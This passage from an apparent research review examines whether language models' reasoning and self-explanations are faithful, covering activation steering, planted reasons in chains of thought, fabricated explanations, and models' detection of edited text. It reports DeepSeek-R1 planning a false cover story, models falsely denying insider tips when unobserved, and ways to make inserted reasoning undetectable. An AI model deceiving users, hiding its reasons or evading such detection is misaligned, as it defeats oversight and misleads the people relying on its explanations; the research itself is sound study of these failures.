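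The failure to steer GPT-OSS 20B could also have a technical cause. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, left this model out of their own steering experiments because they judged that its mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token, needs a different steering method.

Their study is the closest replication on reasoning models, and it had more success. They examined whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call an external tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. Before the first reasoning token, a probe predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on two test sets, When2Call and BFCL. They then steered along the difference between the two averages, as Cox and colleagues did, on 100 examples per direction. The table gives the percentage of decisions that flipped at the highest steering strength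 they used.

| Model and test set | Toward calling a tool | Away from calling a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 62 | 49 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 53 | 26 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 21 | 11 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 79 | 58 |

Training a model to reason at length therefore doesn't reliably protect its decisions from steering. Qwen3-4B was easier to steer on When2Call with thinking on (62 percent toward a tool) than with it off (29 percent), probably because a longer chain gives the vector more tokens to act on.

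As a control, the researchers used a vector for true versus false from an unrelated logic test, and it flipped no decisions. A meaningful vector is a stricter control than a random one, but that result doesn't show whether the control vector disturbed the models at all.

The steered reasoning often contained invented premises. When a user asked to hear "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not play music. Under steering, it identified the same mismatch but reasoned that the user might want the volume function, and set the volume to 100.

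GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted the steered responses into six categories. The counts below combine results from both models and both test sets, and include only flipped decisions on which the two judges agreed.

| What the steered reasoning did | Toward a tool (161 flips) | Away from a tool (88 flips) |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, values or user intentions | 108 | 4 |
| Noted a constraint, then dismissed it | 48 | 0 |
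| Hedged and re-evaluated much more | 0 | 29 |
| Wavered between decisions | 4 | 32 |
| Argued fluently for the new decision | 1 | 23 |

Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the chain of thought often rationalises the flip. Their counts suggest, more specifically, that the kind of damage depends on what it takes to make the new answer look reasonable. Justifying a call to an unsuitable tool usually requires inventing a missing detail or misreading the request, so steering toward the call tends to produce one of these errors. Declining to call a tool requires only doubt, and models steered in that direction almost never invented anything.

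The judges knew which response was steered and in which direction, which may have encouraged them to see rationalisation. The researchers also didn't report how often unsteered models invent details when they call the wrong tool.

*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* extends the finding from yes-or-no decisions to questions with several answer options. In three model families, steering along a direction that marks an answer option as correct made the models invent reasoning for that option. The effect was less common on questions that need step-by-step mathematics.

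### Revealing a habit or creating one

Two processes could have produced the answer about Messi. The model might generally reason backward, settling on an answer and then generating premises that fit it, in which case steering only supplied the wrong answer. Or the vector might have changed what the model recalled, making "basketball player" a more likely continuation, and the model then reasoned forward from that false fact as it normally would. The transcript would look the same in both cases.

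Steered behaviour may also be a poor guide to how a model normally behaves. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common interventions, including shifts along a difference of averages, push activations outside the range a network normally produces. In small constructed networks, such a push could activate otherwise dormant pathways and still produce exactly the behaviour the experimenter predicted. The rise in unreadable answers at high strengths suggests that Cox and colleagues' stronger pushes left the normal range.

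Evidence from unsteered models is therefore more useful here. It shows that answers sometimes come before the reasoning. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, which are far larger than the models above. On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, probes could read the final answer well before the text revealed it. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, the probes started near chance and improved at about the same rate as a reader of the text, most clearly in DeepSeek-R1. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that decide whether to act or abstain. Three quarters of the way through the reasoning, a probe still did no better than a prediction from text alone, but its AUC jumped to 0.976 at the end.

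Even an accurate probe may be detecting the model's next few words rather than its decision. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) probed Qwen3.5-4B just before it named a wrong candidate in the middle of its reasoning. The probe identified the candidate about to appear 97 percent of the time but the eventual answer only 22 percent of the time, close to chance. In a different model and task, Han and colleagues found the final answer easier to decode than the next candidate. Cox and colleagues' probes are less exposed to this problem because they read the activations several sentences before the answer.

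There is little evidence on whether unsteered models also invent premises to support an early answer. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs, although the car has to be there to be washed, and thinking mode rarely helped. A tool that describes activations in words produced "walk" just before the recommendation in 15 of 22 runs (68 percent), compared with 17 percent on unrelated text. It also produced "walk" in five of the six runs that ended correctly with "drive", so an early lean toward walking did not always determine the answer.

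The reasoning in these runs left out the premise that mattered, whereas the reasoning about Messi invented a false one. In the transcript that Jo describes in detail, the model weighed the weather, the effort and the walking speed, and touched on where the car was but never resolved it. This is only one question and one model, but it suggests that an early answer that the model reaches on its own may lead to omissions more than to the falsehoods that steering produces.

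## What models say when asked why they changed their answer

A model can invent a premise in its reasoning before it answers, like the one about Messi, and it can also give an inaccurate explanation afterwards, when a user asks why it answered as it did. If someone has edited the reasoning, a fabricated explanation would leave out the inserted text, which an accurate one would mention.

### A planted reason to omit Einstein

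For *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 questions such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century". For each question, models almost always include one particular item, in this case Einstein. The researchers then used thought injection to give the model a first-person reason for leaving that item out. In the extreme version, the reason is that the model hates humans and Einstein was human. In the plausible version, the reason is that pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name.

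Three open-weight reasoning models answered every question 100 times without an insertion and 100 times with each kind of reason inserted, producing 45,000 lists. The researchers then asked, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?" The table gives the percentage of lists that included the expected item, then the percentage of explanations that disclosed the planted reason.

| Model | Included, no insertion | Included, extreme reason | Included, plausible reason | Disclosed, extreme | Disclosed, plausible |
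|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 26.4 | 43.6 | 5.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 17.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 7.8 | 13.9 | 1.0 | 14.2 |

The insertions changed far more answers than a wrong step in a math problem usually does. A list of great scientists has no correct version to check against, and the inserted text is an instruction, so a model that follows it isn't making an error it could catch.

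DeepSeek-R1 obeyed the extreme reason more often than the plausible one. This may be because the printed extreme reasons end by repeating the instruction ("NO Einstein"), while the plausible ones give it only once. When the researchers removed the capitals and softened the tone but kept the repetition, DeepSeek-R1 still included the item in only 28.1 percent of lists.

A language model, GPT-OSS 20B, sorted the explanations into disclosures, fabrications and evasions. To count as a disclosure, an explanation had to give a reason equivalent to the planted one and attribute it to the model's own decision. A hint such as having "some concerns" about Einstein could fail this test, so Hao and colleagues call their disclosure rates lower bounds. They don't report how the remaining explanations divide between fabrications and evasions. Some of these are vague remarks that there are many great scientists,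 which aren't false explanations.

The paper is also inconsistent about which lists received the follow-up question. In one passage it is all 30,000 lists with an insertion, and in another it is only those that left the item out, or about 24,700 at the reported inclusion rates. The difference matters most for DeepSeek-R1, since a model that listed Einstein has no omission to explain. If its 35.3 percent disclosure rate covers all lists, and every disclosure came from a list without the item, the rate among those lists was about 63 percent. The same correction raises its rate for extreme reasons only from 5.1 to 6.9 percent, so the main result still holds.

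### Whether the model could still read the reason

A model can report the planted reason only if that reason is still in its context, and many chat formats delete earlier reasoning when the user sends a new message. DeepSeek's guide to its hosted models, *Thinking Mode*, states that the chain of thought from previous turns does not carry over unless the model called a tool. According to an older guide, *Reasoning Model*, the service returned an error if a developer sent the reasoning back.

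If the software used in the experiment did the same, the model would receive only a question, a list without Einstein and a request for an explanation. Any reason it gave would be a guess, and it would not be concealing anything.

Hao and colleagues do not state in their method description whether the planted text stayed in the conversation. Their results suggest that it did, at least some of the time, because Qwen3-235B disclosed planted motives that it could hardly have guessed from a list of scientists. It disclosed the hatred of humans in 17.9 percent of its explanations and, in a further test, a wish to deceive humans in 19.6 percent.

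The rates for the other two models are less informative. The judge disagreed with the majority vote of three human annotators on 6.4 percent of 500 sampled explanations, so a disclosure rate between 1 and 5 percent could be mostly judging error. Qwen3-8B's 14.2 percent for plausible reasons could include lucky guesses, since the planted objection to Coca-Cola, that people consume too much sugar, is one a model could guess. In a printed transcript, DeepSeek-R1's response to a question about Einstein gives resentment toward humanity as the reason for excluding him. The planted text was clearly available to the model in that run, which used a special prompt, described below.

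The researchers included a control meant to show that the models would report a planted reason when it was harmless. Hao and colleagues' earlier version of the paper, from March 2026, did not have this control. The researchers planted the reason that Newton lived too early for a list of 20th-century scientists, then asked why Newton was missing. All three models gave that reason more than 95 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the judge can recognise a disclosure. But a model that had never seen the planted text would give the same answer, because Newton did live too early.

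The other reference point has the same weakness. When nothing was inserted, the models' explanations for including an item agreed with their earlier reasoning at least 96 percent of the time. But the reasons for including Einstein are common knowledge, so models could give them without reading that reasoning. A stronger control would plant a harmless reason that models couldn't guess, such as a rule against surnames that begin with a vowel. If they reported the rule, that would show they could read it.

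One small case study avoids the problem. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 for the five most important American presidents and put an extreme reason for omitting Lincoln in one of three places. When the reason was in the user's message, the model treated it as the user's request and later said so. When it was in the system prompt, the model followed the instruction but explained that it had favoured presidents who changed the nation's borders or its structure of government. Deleted reasoning cannot account for that explanation, because the system prompt stays in the conversation throughout. When the reason was in the chain of thought, the model gave a similar story about selection criteria.

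These are single transcripts, so they establish only that a model can fabricate an explanation even when the real instruction is in its context. It is still unknown how much of the main result is due to missing text. Publishing the exact input the model received with the follow-up question would settle this.

### Choices that people and models never made

Psychologists have a related test called choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly swaps what a person chose and asks for the reasons behind the choice. In the original experiments, with photographs of faces, people noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time. Wenbin Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the test for both people and language models. (This is not the Wu who studied s1-32B.)

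Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI-written responses and picked the better one. For four of the pairs, they then saw the response they had rejected, labeled as their selection, and had to explain why they had chosen it. They missed 91 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four. One participant chose a response that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus, then praised the swapped-in response, which claims that Lucifer is a planet, as "specific and accurate".

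Participants were partly aware of some of the swaps they missed. Some justifications fitted the original choice better than the displayed one, and 40 percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, sometimes only in a questionnaire at the end. The swaps were also hard to spot because the texts were unfamiliar and the page no longer showed the two responses side by side.

The models had an easier task because their choices and reasons stayed in the conversation. Fifteen models chose between two responses and explained why. Wu then told each model it had made the opposite choice, in the form "Great, so you preferred Response A", and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5 percent of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1 to 33.0 percent.

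When a model accepted a false claim about its earlier choice, it could directly contradict itself. In a pilot run, DeepSeek-V3 first chose Response B and called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive". When it was then told that it had preferred A, it praised A as focused and clear and criticised B for a confusing tangent.

In another condition, the models' first answer was only a label, without reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate for false attributions rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Three other models became significantly more likely to accept them, one became less likely, and six still caught nearly all of them. Wu concludes that some models detect the error by shallow matching against their earlier text, while others re-evaluate the two responses.

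DeepSeek-R1's earlier answer, the label "B", was still in the conversation, yet the model argued for A about half the time. Wu removed the chain of thought from the reasoning models' output in both conditions, so the difference must come from the reasons in the visible answer. A recorded choice is evidently easier to override when no argument accompanies it. This slightly weakens the missing-context objection to Hao and colleagues' study, since a model may fail to use text that is in its context.

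Deference to the user could explain part of the result. When Wu attributed the choice correctly but told the models that the other response was much better and that they should reconsider, the median acceptance rate was 91.4 percent across the 13 models with a clean version of the test. A model that accepts a false attribution may be going along with the user without having lost track of what it chose. Hao and colleagues' question puts less of this pressure on the model because it does not suggest a wrong reason.

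### A forced word and an earlier injection

The experiments above changed the text that a model could read when explaining itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) also changed the model's activations. Lindsey works at Anthropic and had access to the activations of Claude models.

The experiment has three steps:

1. The model reads a sentence and has to give the word that comes to mind.
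2. Lindsey prefills the reply with a random word, such as "bread", that has nothing to do with the sentence.
3. Lindsey asks whether the model meant to say that word or whether it was an accident.

Claude models usually say they didn't intend the forced word. To see what this judgment depends on, Lindsey used concept injection, adding a vector for "bread" while the model processed the sentence before the forced word. Claude Opus 4.1 was then more likely to accept the word as intended, and it invented a reason why the sentence had brought bread to mind. In one example, it found its own reason bizarre and backed away from it. In another, the reason was plausible enough that the model asserted it confidently.

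Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Injecting a random concept did not work as well as injecting one that matched the forced word. Timing also mattered, since adding the matching vector afterwards, while the model was reading the question about its intention, did not reduce how often it disowned the word. If the vector had simply made "bread" seem more acceptable at the moment of answering, the later injection should have worked too.

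The timing could matter because the model processes the later question using keys and values stored from the earlier text. An injection during the sentence leaves traces of "bread" in the keys and values from before the word appeared, as there would be if the model had been about to produce the word itself. The later injection leaves those earlier keys and values unchanged.

The size of the effect is harder to judge. Lindsey tried many layers and injection strengths and compared models by the largest reduction found, which favours high results. The measure also counts only whether the model calls the word an accident, so a reply that claims the word and then backs away from that claim still counts toward the reduction. Opus 4 and 4.1 had the largest reductions, and many other Claude models had smaller ones. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that open models often confused concept injections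 with manipulated prompts, which raises a related doubt about a different test of Lindsey's.

Even so, the experiment shows that a model can fabricate an explanation without trying to hide anything. The model's account of why it thought of bread is false, because Lindsey supplied the word. But nothing in the model's context or stored state identifies the word as someone else's, and the injected traces suggest it was the model's own, so the model has no truer account to withhold.

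### Explanations that follow a choice

A model can also give an explanation for a choice it had no reason to make, even when its activations have not been edited. Shkolnikov (2026) demonstrated this in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* with a guessing game played by Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The user presents ten numbered options and asks the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Later, the user asks which option it chose.

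Every game has the same transcript up to that question, so the model's internal state is also the same, and no game can contain a secret choice that differs from the others. Yet the models named an option when asked, and their answers were spread across all ten. Shkolnikov uses "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating such an answer as a report of an earlier decision.

The models could keep to a secret choice when they were given one. When the system prompt specified option 8 as the secret choice, they gave that option about 99.9 percent of the probability. In a variant that asked for the value listed at that option, both models gave the correct value in all 160 cases.

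Shkolnikov then let the sampling program pick an option and put it into the conversation. In about 99 percent of the continuations, the model's later answers matched that option, and its explanations justified it. The explanations came after the choice, so they cannot have caused it. When the prompt supplied both a choice and a reason (that the option was even-numbered), the models gave that reason.

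This supports a general account of explanations in which a model asked for a reason writes the one that best fits the text in its context. The explanation can be accurate if that text contains the real reason, but the model writes a plausible reason even if it doesn't. Choosing between numbered options is an extreme case because there is rarely a good reason to prefer one. When a decision follows pages of working, the model has much more to report.

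*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) suggests that newer models behave similarly. Six frontier models tried to identify text by a teenage author, then learned the correct answer and had to explain their reasoning. They blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 explanations. DeepSeek V4 used a form of the word "stereotype" in its explanations in 68 of 114 sessions, often to criticise its own reasoning. The paper concludes that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its judgment. That is a reasonable default, but nobody knows why the models chose as they did, so some of their self-criticism may be correct.

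### Whether models conceal the reason

Hao and colleagues write that models "conceal" the influence of the planted text. That word implies that a model has access to the real reason and gives a different one to keep the user from learning it. A missing or false explanation does not by itself amount to concealment.

People often give false reasons without meeting that condition. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes some patients with brain lesions who confidently explain their behaviour with false reasons that they believe. It also cites Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 work, in which healthy people explained their preferences with plausible reasons that had not influenced those preferences. The participants in Wu's study who defended a swapped response were not hiding their real choice either.

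The best behavioural evidence for concealment is that disclosure depends on what the model would have to admit. Qwen3-235B disclosed plausible planted reasons 70.9 percent of the time, about four times as often as extreme ones. Plausible reasons are easier to guess, which may explain part of the gap, but guessing probably doesn't account for most of the 70.9 percent, because the judge required the specific planted reason.

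Hao and colleagues also tested whether the hateful wording caused the low disclosure rates. With a softer version of the extreme reason, the rates were 6.6 percent for DeepSeek-R1, 19.2 percent for Qwen3-235B and 3.1 percent for Qwen3-8B. When the reason expressed a wish to deceive humans instead of hatred, they were 4.7, 19.6 and 2.8 percent. All of these are close to the original rates, so neither shouting nor hatred is necessary for low disclosure. However, developers train models not to endorse hating or deceiving people, so a general reluctance to repeat objectionable statements could produce the same figures without any aim of misleading the user.

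Two DeepSeek-R1 transcripts include the model's reasoning about the follow-up question. In the first, the model refers back to its "private vendetta" against Einstein, rules out revealing it and plans a cover story about dates. It reasons that Einstein's main work, from 1905 to 1915, was "technically pre-20th-century", which is false, and ends with "the user must never know". In the second, the model plans to present the omission as a deliberate and provocative choice. It never mentions hatred, and it could have taken the idea of a deliberate choice from its visible answer, which had already called the omission notable.

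The first transcript fits the word "conceal" well, but the prompt may have encouraged concealment. A system message told the model that its thinking section was private and that the user could not see it without permission. The planted text added that leaving out Einstein was the model's own decision, not the user's request. These lines describe a character with a shameful motive and a place to hide it, and a model continuing the text might well write the cover-up that such a character would attempt. Shkolnikov compares a similar case to a person reading from a misleading script, where the listener may be deceived but the strategy came from the script. Hao and colleagues do not include the privacy message in their description of the main experiment, so the transcripts are weak evidence about the reasoning behind that experiment's 30,000 explanations.

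The researchers looked for further evidence in the activations of Qwen3-8B. They built vectors for three traits (sycophantic, evil and dishonest) by contrasting examples, then measured how closely activations during the explanations aligned with each vector. For extreme reasons, the highest correlations for any item were 0.56 for sycophancy, 0.44 for evil and 0.41 for dishonesty, and typical correlations were lower. If the models were lying, the dishonesty vector should arguably align most strongly, but it had the weakest alignment.

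A second comparison is more informative because it uses the activation at the last token before the explanation begins. The average projection onto the sycophancy vector was −0.26 without an insertion, −0.29 before explanations that disclosed an extreme reason, and +0.25 before those that did not. Hao and colleagues argue that this rules out a general tendency to please the user in follow-up replies. The difference at least suggests that something had changed before the model wrote its first word.

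It is unclear what differed. Qwen3-8B disclosed in only 1.0 percent of cases, about 50 in total, and 24 of those came from a single question. The researchers describe the sets of questions as matched, but with so few cases, the topic could still have influenced the result. The sycophancy vector may also partly represent something else, as happened with Xenos and colleagues' topic-skewed examples. Subtracting the vector and checking whether disclosure increased would test whether it has any causal role. Another difficulty is that Qwen3-8B is the model with the least evidence that the planted text was still readable.

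Shkolnikov describes a more direct test of concealment that varies what the listener already knows. In a simulated stock-trading scenario, the model has acted on a secret tip about a merger, and a manager asks whether it received non-public information. The manager has already seen the tip in one version and knows only what the model reports in the other. When the manager had not seen the tip, the preference for a false denial was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen, even though denying it brought no financial advantage.

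Since the facts were the same in both versions, the difference is evidence that the models' answers depended on whether the listener could be misled. The effect was much larger when the question was phrased positively (59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen) than when it was phrased negatively (8 points and 1 point).

Hao and colleagues could adapt this test by telling the model, in half of the runs, that the user has already read its reasoning. The planted text would have to stay in the conversation in every run. If disclosure rose sharply when the model was told this, "conceal" would be a fair description. If disclosure stayed the same, it would be more likely that the model was reluctant to repeat the planted reason or hadn't used it.

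## Whether models notice an edit, and whether noticing helps

If a model could tell which parts of its reasoning someone else had inserted, it could mention them when a user asked for its reasons and discount them while it worked. Detecting an edit and resisting it are separate abilities. A model detects an edit when it reports that a text or an internal state was not its own. It resists an edit when it moves away from where the edit leads, whether or not it mentions an edit. For example, a model that writes "Wait, that's wrong" after an inserted error and returns to the correct answer has resisted the edit without detecting it, because it treats the error as its own.

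### Noticing altered text

Wang and colleagues define prefill awareness as a model's ability to tell inserted or edited text from its own output. To measure it, they needed questions that a model would normally answer the same way each time. They generated 1,527 harmless choices, such as indie games or blockbusters, and asked each model every question in seven wordings. They kept only the questions on which the model chose the same option all seven times, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They used harmless topics because a model that rejects inserted text about seizing power may be refusing the content without recognising that someone else wrote it.

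The researchers then inserted text arguing for the option the model did not prefer. They placed it in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer or in an earlier turn. If the model's final choice differed from the option the inserted text argued for, they counted this as resistance. To measure detection, they afterwards asked the model whether it had written all of its earlier text, and had it answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

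Claude Opus 4.5 scored 67.6 percent on detection and 48.6 percent on resistance when its reasoning was altered. The detection score is a balanced accuracy, the average of the share of altered texts that the model flags and the share of unaltered texts that it accepts. Guessing gives 50 percent. Opus 4.5 never flagged an unaltered text, so its score means it caught about 35 percent of the edits.

| What the researchers altered | Flagged | Flagged but followed | Resisted without flagging |
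|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 11% | 25% |
| Opening of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

In 32 to 40 percent of trials, depending on where the edit was, the model either noticed the edit or resisted it, but not both. Opus 4.5 followed four fifths of the altered openings it flagged. It rarely flagged a false earlier turn, but often returned to its usual preference anyway.

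Detection rates varied widely among other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 89 percent of the altered reasoning, far more than Opus 4.5, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 flagged almost none. The last three are open-weight models, like those used in most published experiments with edited reasoning, which suggests that detection had little influence on those experiments.

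### What gives an edit away

Style was the main clue for the Claude models. When a different model reworded the inserted text without changing its argument, the odds of detection rose by a factor of 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Haiku 4.5. Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 34 to 6 percent for reasoning, and from 35 percent to zero for openings, when the model that wrote the insertions was given five samples of the target's normal answers to imitate.

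At least one of the models that flagged almost nothing was still sensitive to style. Gemma 3 27B flagged 1.0 percent of insertions in all capitals but 95.7 percent of those in a cutesy internet dialect. It may just have a very high threshold for treating text as foreign.

The edits to Opus 4.5's reasoning were in an imitation thinking block, which further complicates the result. When the model was allowed to explain its verdicts, 97 percent of its explanations for flagging altered reasoning cited an unusual structure, mainly the visible tag that opens the block. The test would tell us little about hidden reasoning if the tag gave the edits away, but the unaltered answers printed in the paper contain the same tag. With explanations allowed, balanced accuracy on reasoning that opposed the model's preference was 96 percent, so the model wrongly flagged at most 8 percent of the unaltered answers.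 If the other unaltered answers also had the tag, the model must have used something else to tell the two groups apart, and its explanations may be partly fabricated.

In the same comparison, balanced accuracy was only 72 percent when the model had to answer immediately. Detection was also lower in every condition when the question did not mention prefill attacks.

Longer transcripts contain more of these incidental clues. Wang and colleagues collected programming sessions, other agent tasks and chats from six models, then asked models whether the assistant's turns were their own. With the basic wording of the question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80.0 percent on programming sessions and 52.3 percent on chats, while GPT-5.2 had 41.0 percent on programming sessions and 74.0 percent on chats. If models were recognising their own work, their accuracy should not depend so heavily on the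 type of work.

Task success explains part of this. Some models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim a programming session as their own if it had solved the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a successful bug fix that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written, and added, "I remember the whole thinking process."

Hidden formatting is another confound. The software that reloaded saved transcripts attached tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Human readers could not see these tags, but the models received them, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as evidence. On chats, leaving the tags in raised the paper's "attribution rate", apparently the share of "not me" answers, from 10 to 34 percent.

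All of these detection rates come from asking the models about edits. In another test, 14 models received conversations in which the researchers had replaced one of the assistant's turns. When told only to continue, the models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

### Whether detection leads to resistance

Based on the table and the overall resistance rate, Opus 4.5 resisted about two thirds of the reasoning edits it flagged and about two fifths of those it did not. Noticing an edit may help a model resist it, but resisting may also have helped the model notice, because the question about authorship came after the answer. By then, a model that had resisted could see reasoning in favour of one option followed by a choice of the other, which was a clue that the reasoning had been edited.

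A better test is to change how often models detect an edit and see whether their resistance to it changes too. Rewording the inserted text made the Claude models much more likely to flag it but had no consistent effect on resistance. Imitating the target model's style nearly eliminated detection in Opus 4.5, while resistance fell by less. Neither result fits the idea that models resist an edit mainly because they notice it.

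The model's preferences explain resistance better than detection does. In all eight models, the odds of resistance were 6.5 to 32 times higher when the inserted text opposed the model's usual choice than when it agreed. Opus 4.5 also resisted more on questions it answered more consistently beforehand, while its detection rate stayed flat.

The gap between resisting an edit and detecting it was even wider on questions about ethics and AI conduct. Opus 4.5's resistance to altered reasoning rose from 48.7 to 86.8 percent, but its balanced detection accuracy fell from 67.2 to 52.7 percent, close to guessing. When it objected to the inserted text, it attributed the problem to the question or to its own mistake. For example, one planted answer said that waking a niece for school was immoral. Opus 4.5 reversed that verdict and described the planted answer as its own overthinking.

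Detection rose by 24 to 28 points and resistance by 17 to 45 when the system prompt included a warning to Opus 4.5 that some of its text might not be its own. However, the warning also included an instruction not to be steered by such text, so resistance could have risen even without better detection. The warning also raised the rate of apparent resistance from 1 to 12 percent when the earlier turn was unaltered, so the model sometimes abandoned its own answer.

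Resisting an edit can also make the output less coherent. In one randomly chosen example, the inserted reasoning favoured knitting a scarf over folding origami. Opus 4.5 finished the sentence by suggesting that yarn might be more enjoyable than paper, then closed the thinking block and chose origami, its usual preference, which contradicted the reasoning it had just completed. A judge model labelled about 35 percent of the resisted reasoning edits "silent drift", meaning the model reached its usual answer without acknowledging the inserted position. Some of these continuations did argue against that position, so not all were incoherent.

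### Restarting while steering continues

Activation steering inserts no text for a model to flag, but the model can still notice that its answer has gone off topic. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues tested this in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) with 38 practical questions, such as how to calculate a probability or fold a fitted sheet. They steered five models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families toward an unrelated concept at every token. The steering vectors came from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations into features, some of which represent recognisable concepts.

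The researchers set the strength for each concept so that a model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. A judge model split each answer into attempts wherever the answering model explicitly started again, then scored each attempt. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a better explanation, which still included a stray reference to a law of optics. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75.

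Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 percent of 4,877 steered answers. About half of those restarts improved the answer, or 3.8 percent of all steered answers, compared with less than 1 percent for the four smaller models. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 answers.

Size may not explain the difference between the models. They also differed in training, and McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B at a layer chosen partly because it gave clearer self-correction. The measure also misses cases where a model returns to the topic without saying so. The researchers tried a broader judge to catch these cases, but a human rater gave an average of only 3.3 to the answers that the judge had rated at least 8 out of 10 for recovery.

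The researchers tested whether restarting requires an internal sense of being steered by prefilling the off-topic openings of steered answers into the same model with steering switched off. The unsteered model corrected itself in 7.0 to 13.5 percent of cases, depending on the length of the opening, and about 95 percent of the corrections improved the answer. A steered model given the same questions corrected itself in 2 to 3 percent of cases, and only about half of those corrections helped. Reading off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and continued steering seems to weaken self-correction.

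The evidence that steering affects how well repairs work is stronger than the evidence that it affects how often they happen. The steered comparison included only questions that had produced long off-topic answers, so it left out questions where the model had corrected itself early. Across all questions, the steered model restarted 7.4 percent of the time, which is within the range for the unsteered model. This selection is less likely to explain the gap in success, because about half of the steered restarts also helped in the main experiment. The unsteered success rate comes from only about 70 corrections, but a drop from 95 to 50 percent is too large to be chance.

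### What happens after a restart

Once a model has written a few sentences on the right topic, those sentences should help keep it on topic. McKenzie and colleagues tested whether this effect was enough to explain how Llama-3.3-70B recovered. They took 447 answers in which the model had recovered and scored three kinds of steered text for relevance. Text without an on-topic opening scored 8.7. Text that continued a supplied on-topic passage, the same length as the model's own corrected text, scored 30.4. The model's own text after the restart scored 54.5.

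The researchers conclude that on-topic context explains roughly half of the improvement, and suggest that the rest could come from the correction's particular wording or from internal processes that resist the steering. But the comparison favours the model's own text, because those 447 answers were chosen for having successful corrections, while the continuations after the supplied passage were new and could fail. Generating several new continuations from just after each restart would remove this advantage.

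The researchers also looked for internal processes involved in restarting and found 26 features whose activity differed between questions paired with their own answers and questions paired with answers to other questions. Switching off all 26 during steering reduced restarts from 7.4 to 5.5 percent and successful restarts from 3.8 to 2.8 percent. Switching off random features with similar activity did not reduce either rate. The 26 features therefore contribute to restarting, but most restarts happen without them.

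They aren't a clean off-topic detector either, since about half were no more active on mismatched answers than on matched ones. On 20 new questions, switching off the full set lowered the rate of successful restarts from 5.0 to 3.8 percent, or about 9 successes instead of 12. This is a 24 percent reduction, although the text of the paper gives 30 to 45 percent.

Telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic had a much larger effect. Llama-3.3-70B's restart rate rose from 7.4 to 31.7 percent, and its rate of successful restarts rose from 3.8 to 14.8 percent. About half of the restarts were successful with or without the instruction.

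Fine-tuning produced a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained it on synthetic answers that went off topic and then corrected themselves, computing the loss only on the correction so that the model would not learn to go off topic. The more of these examples they used, the more often the model restarted its answer under steering, but each restart was no more likely to help. As with a forced "Wait", making a model reconsider is easier than improving its second attempt.

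### Reporting an injected concept

When a model restarts under steering, it can read the text that came before. Lindsey instead tested whether Claude models could report a concept injection before it had affected anything they wrote. Lindsey told each model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The injection lasted from just before this question until the end of the reply. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it detected a thought before mentioning the concept, named the concept correctly and remained coherent.

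Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the network. Without an injection, the standard Claude models never falsely claimed to detect one in 100 trials, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. Injections did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no".

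The model didn't report most injections, even when they visibly affected its reply. After an injection of "ocean", it wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Strong injections could take over the reply or garble it. Detection depended on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept.

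This experiment's main strength is the order of events, because a model that claims to detect an injection before writing about the concept can't have inferred the injection from its own words. But the model had no other task that the injection could disrupt, so the experiment doesn't show whether noticing an injected concept would help a model reason correctly despite it.

### A "yes" that does not reach the output

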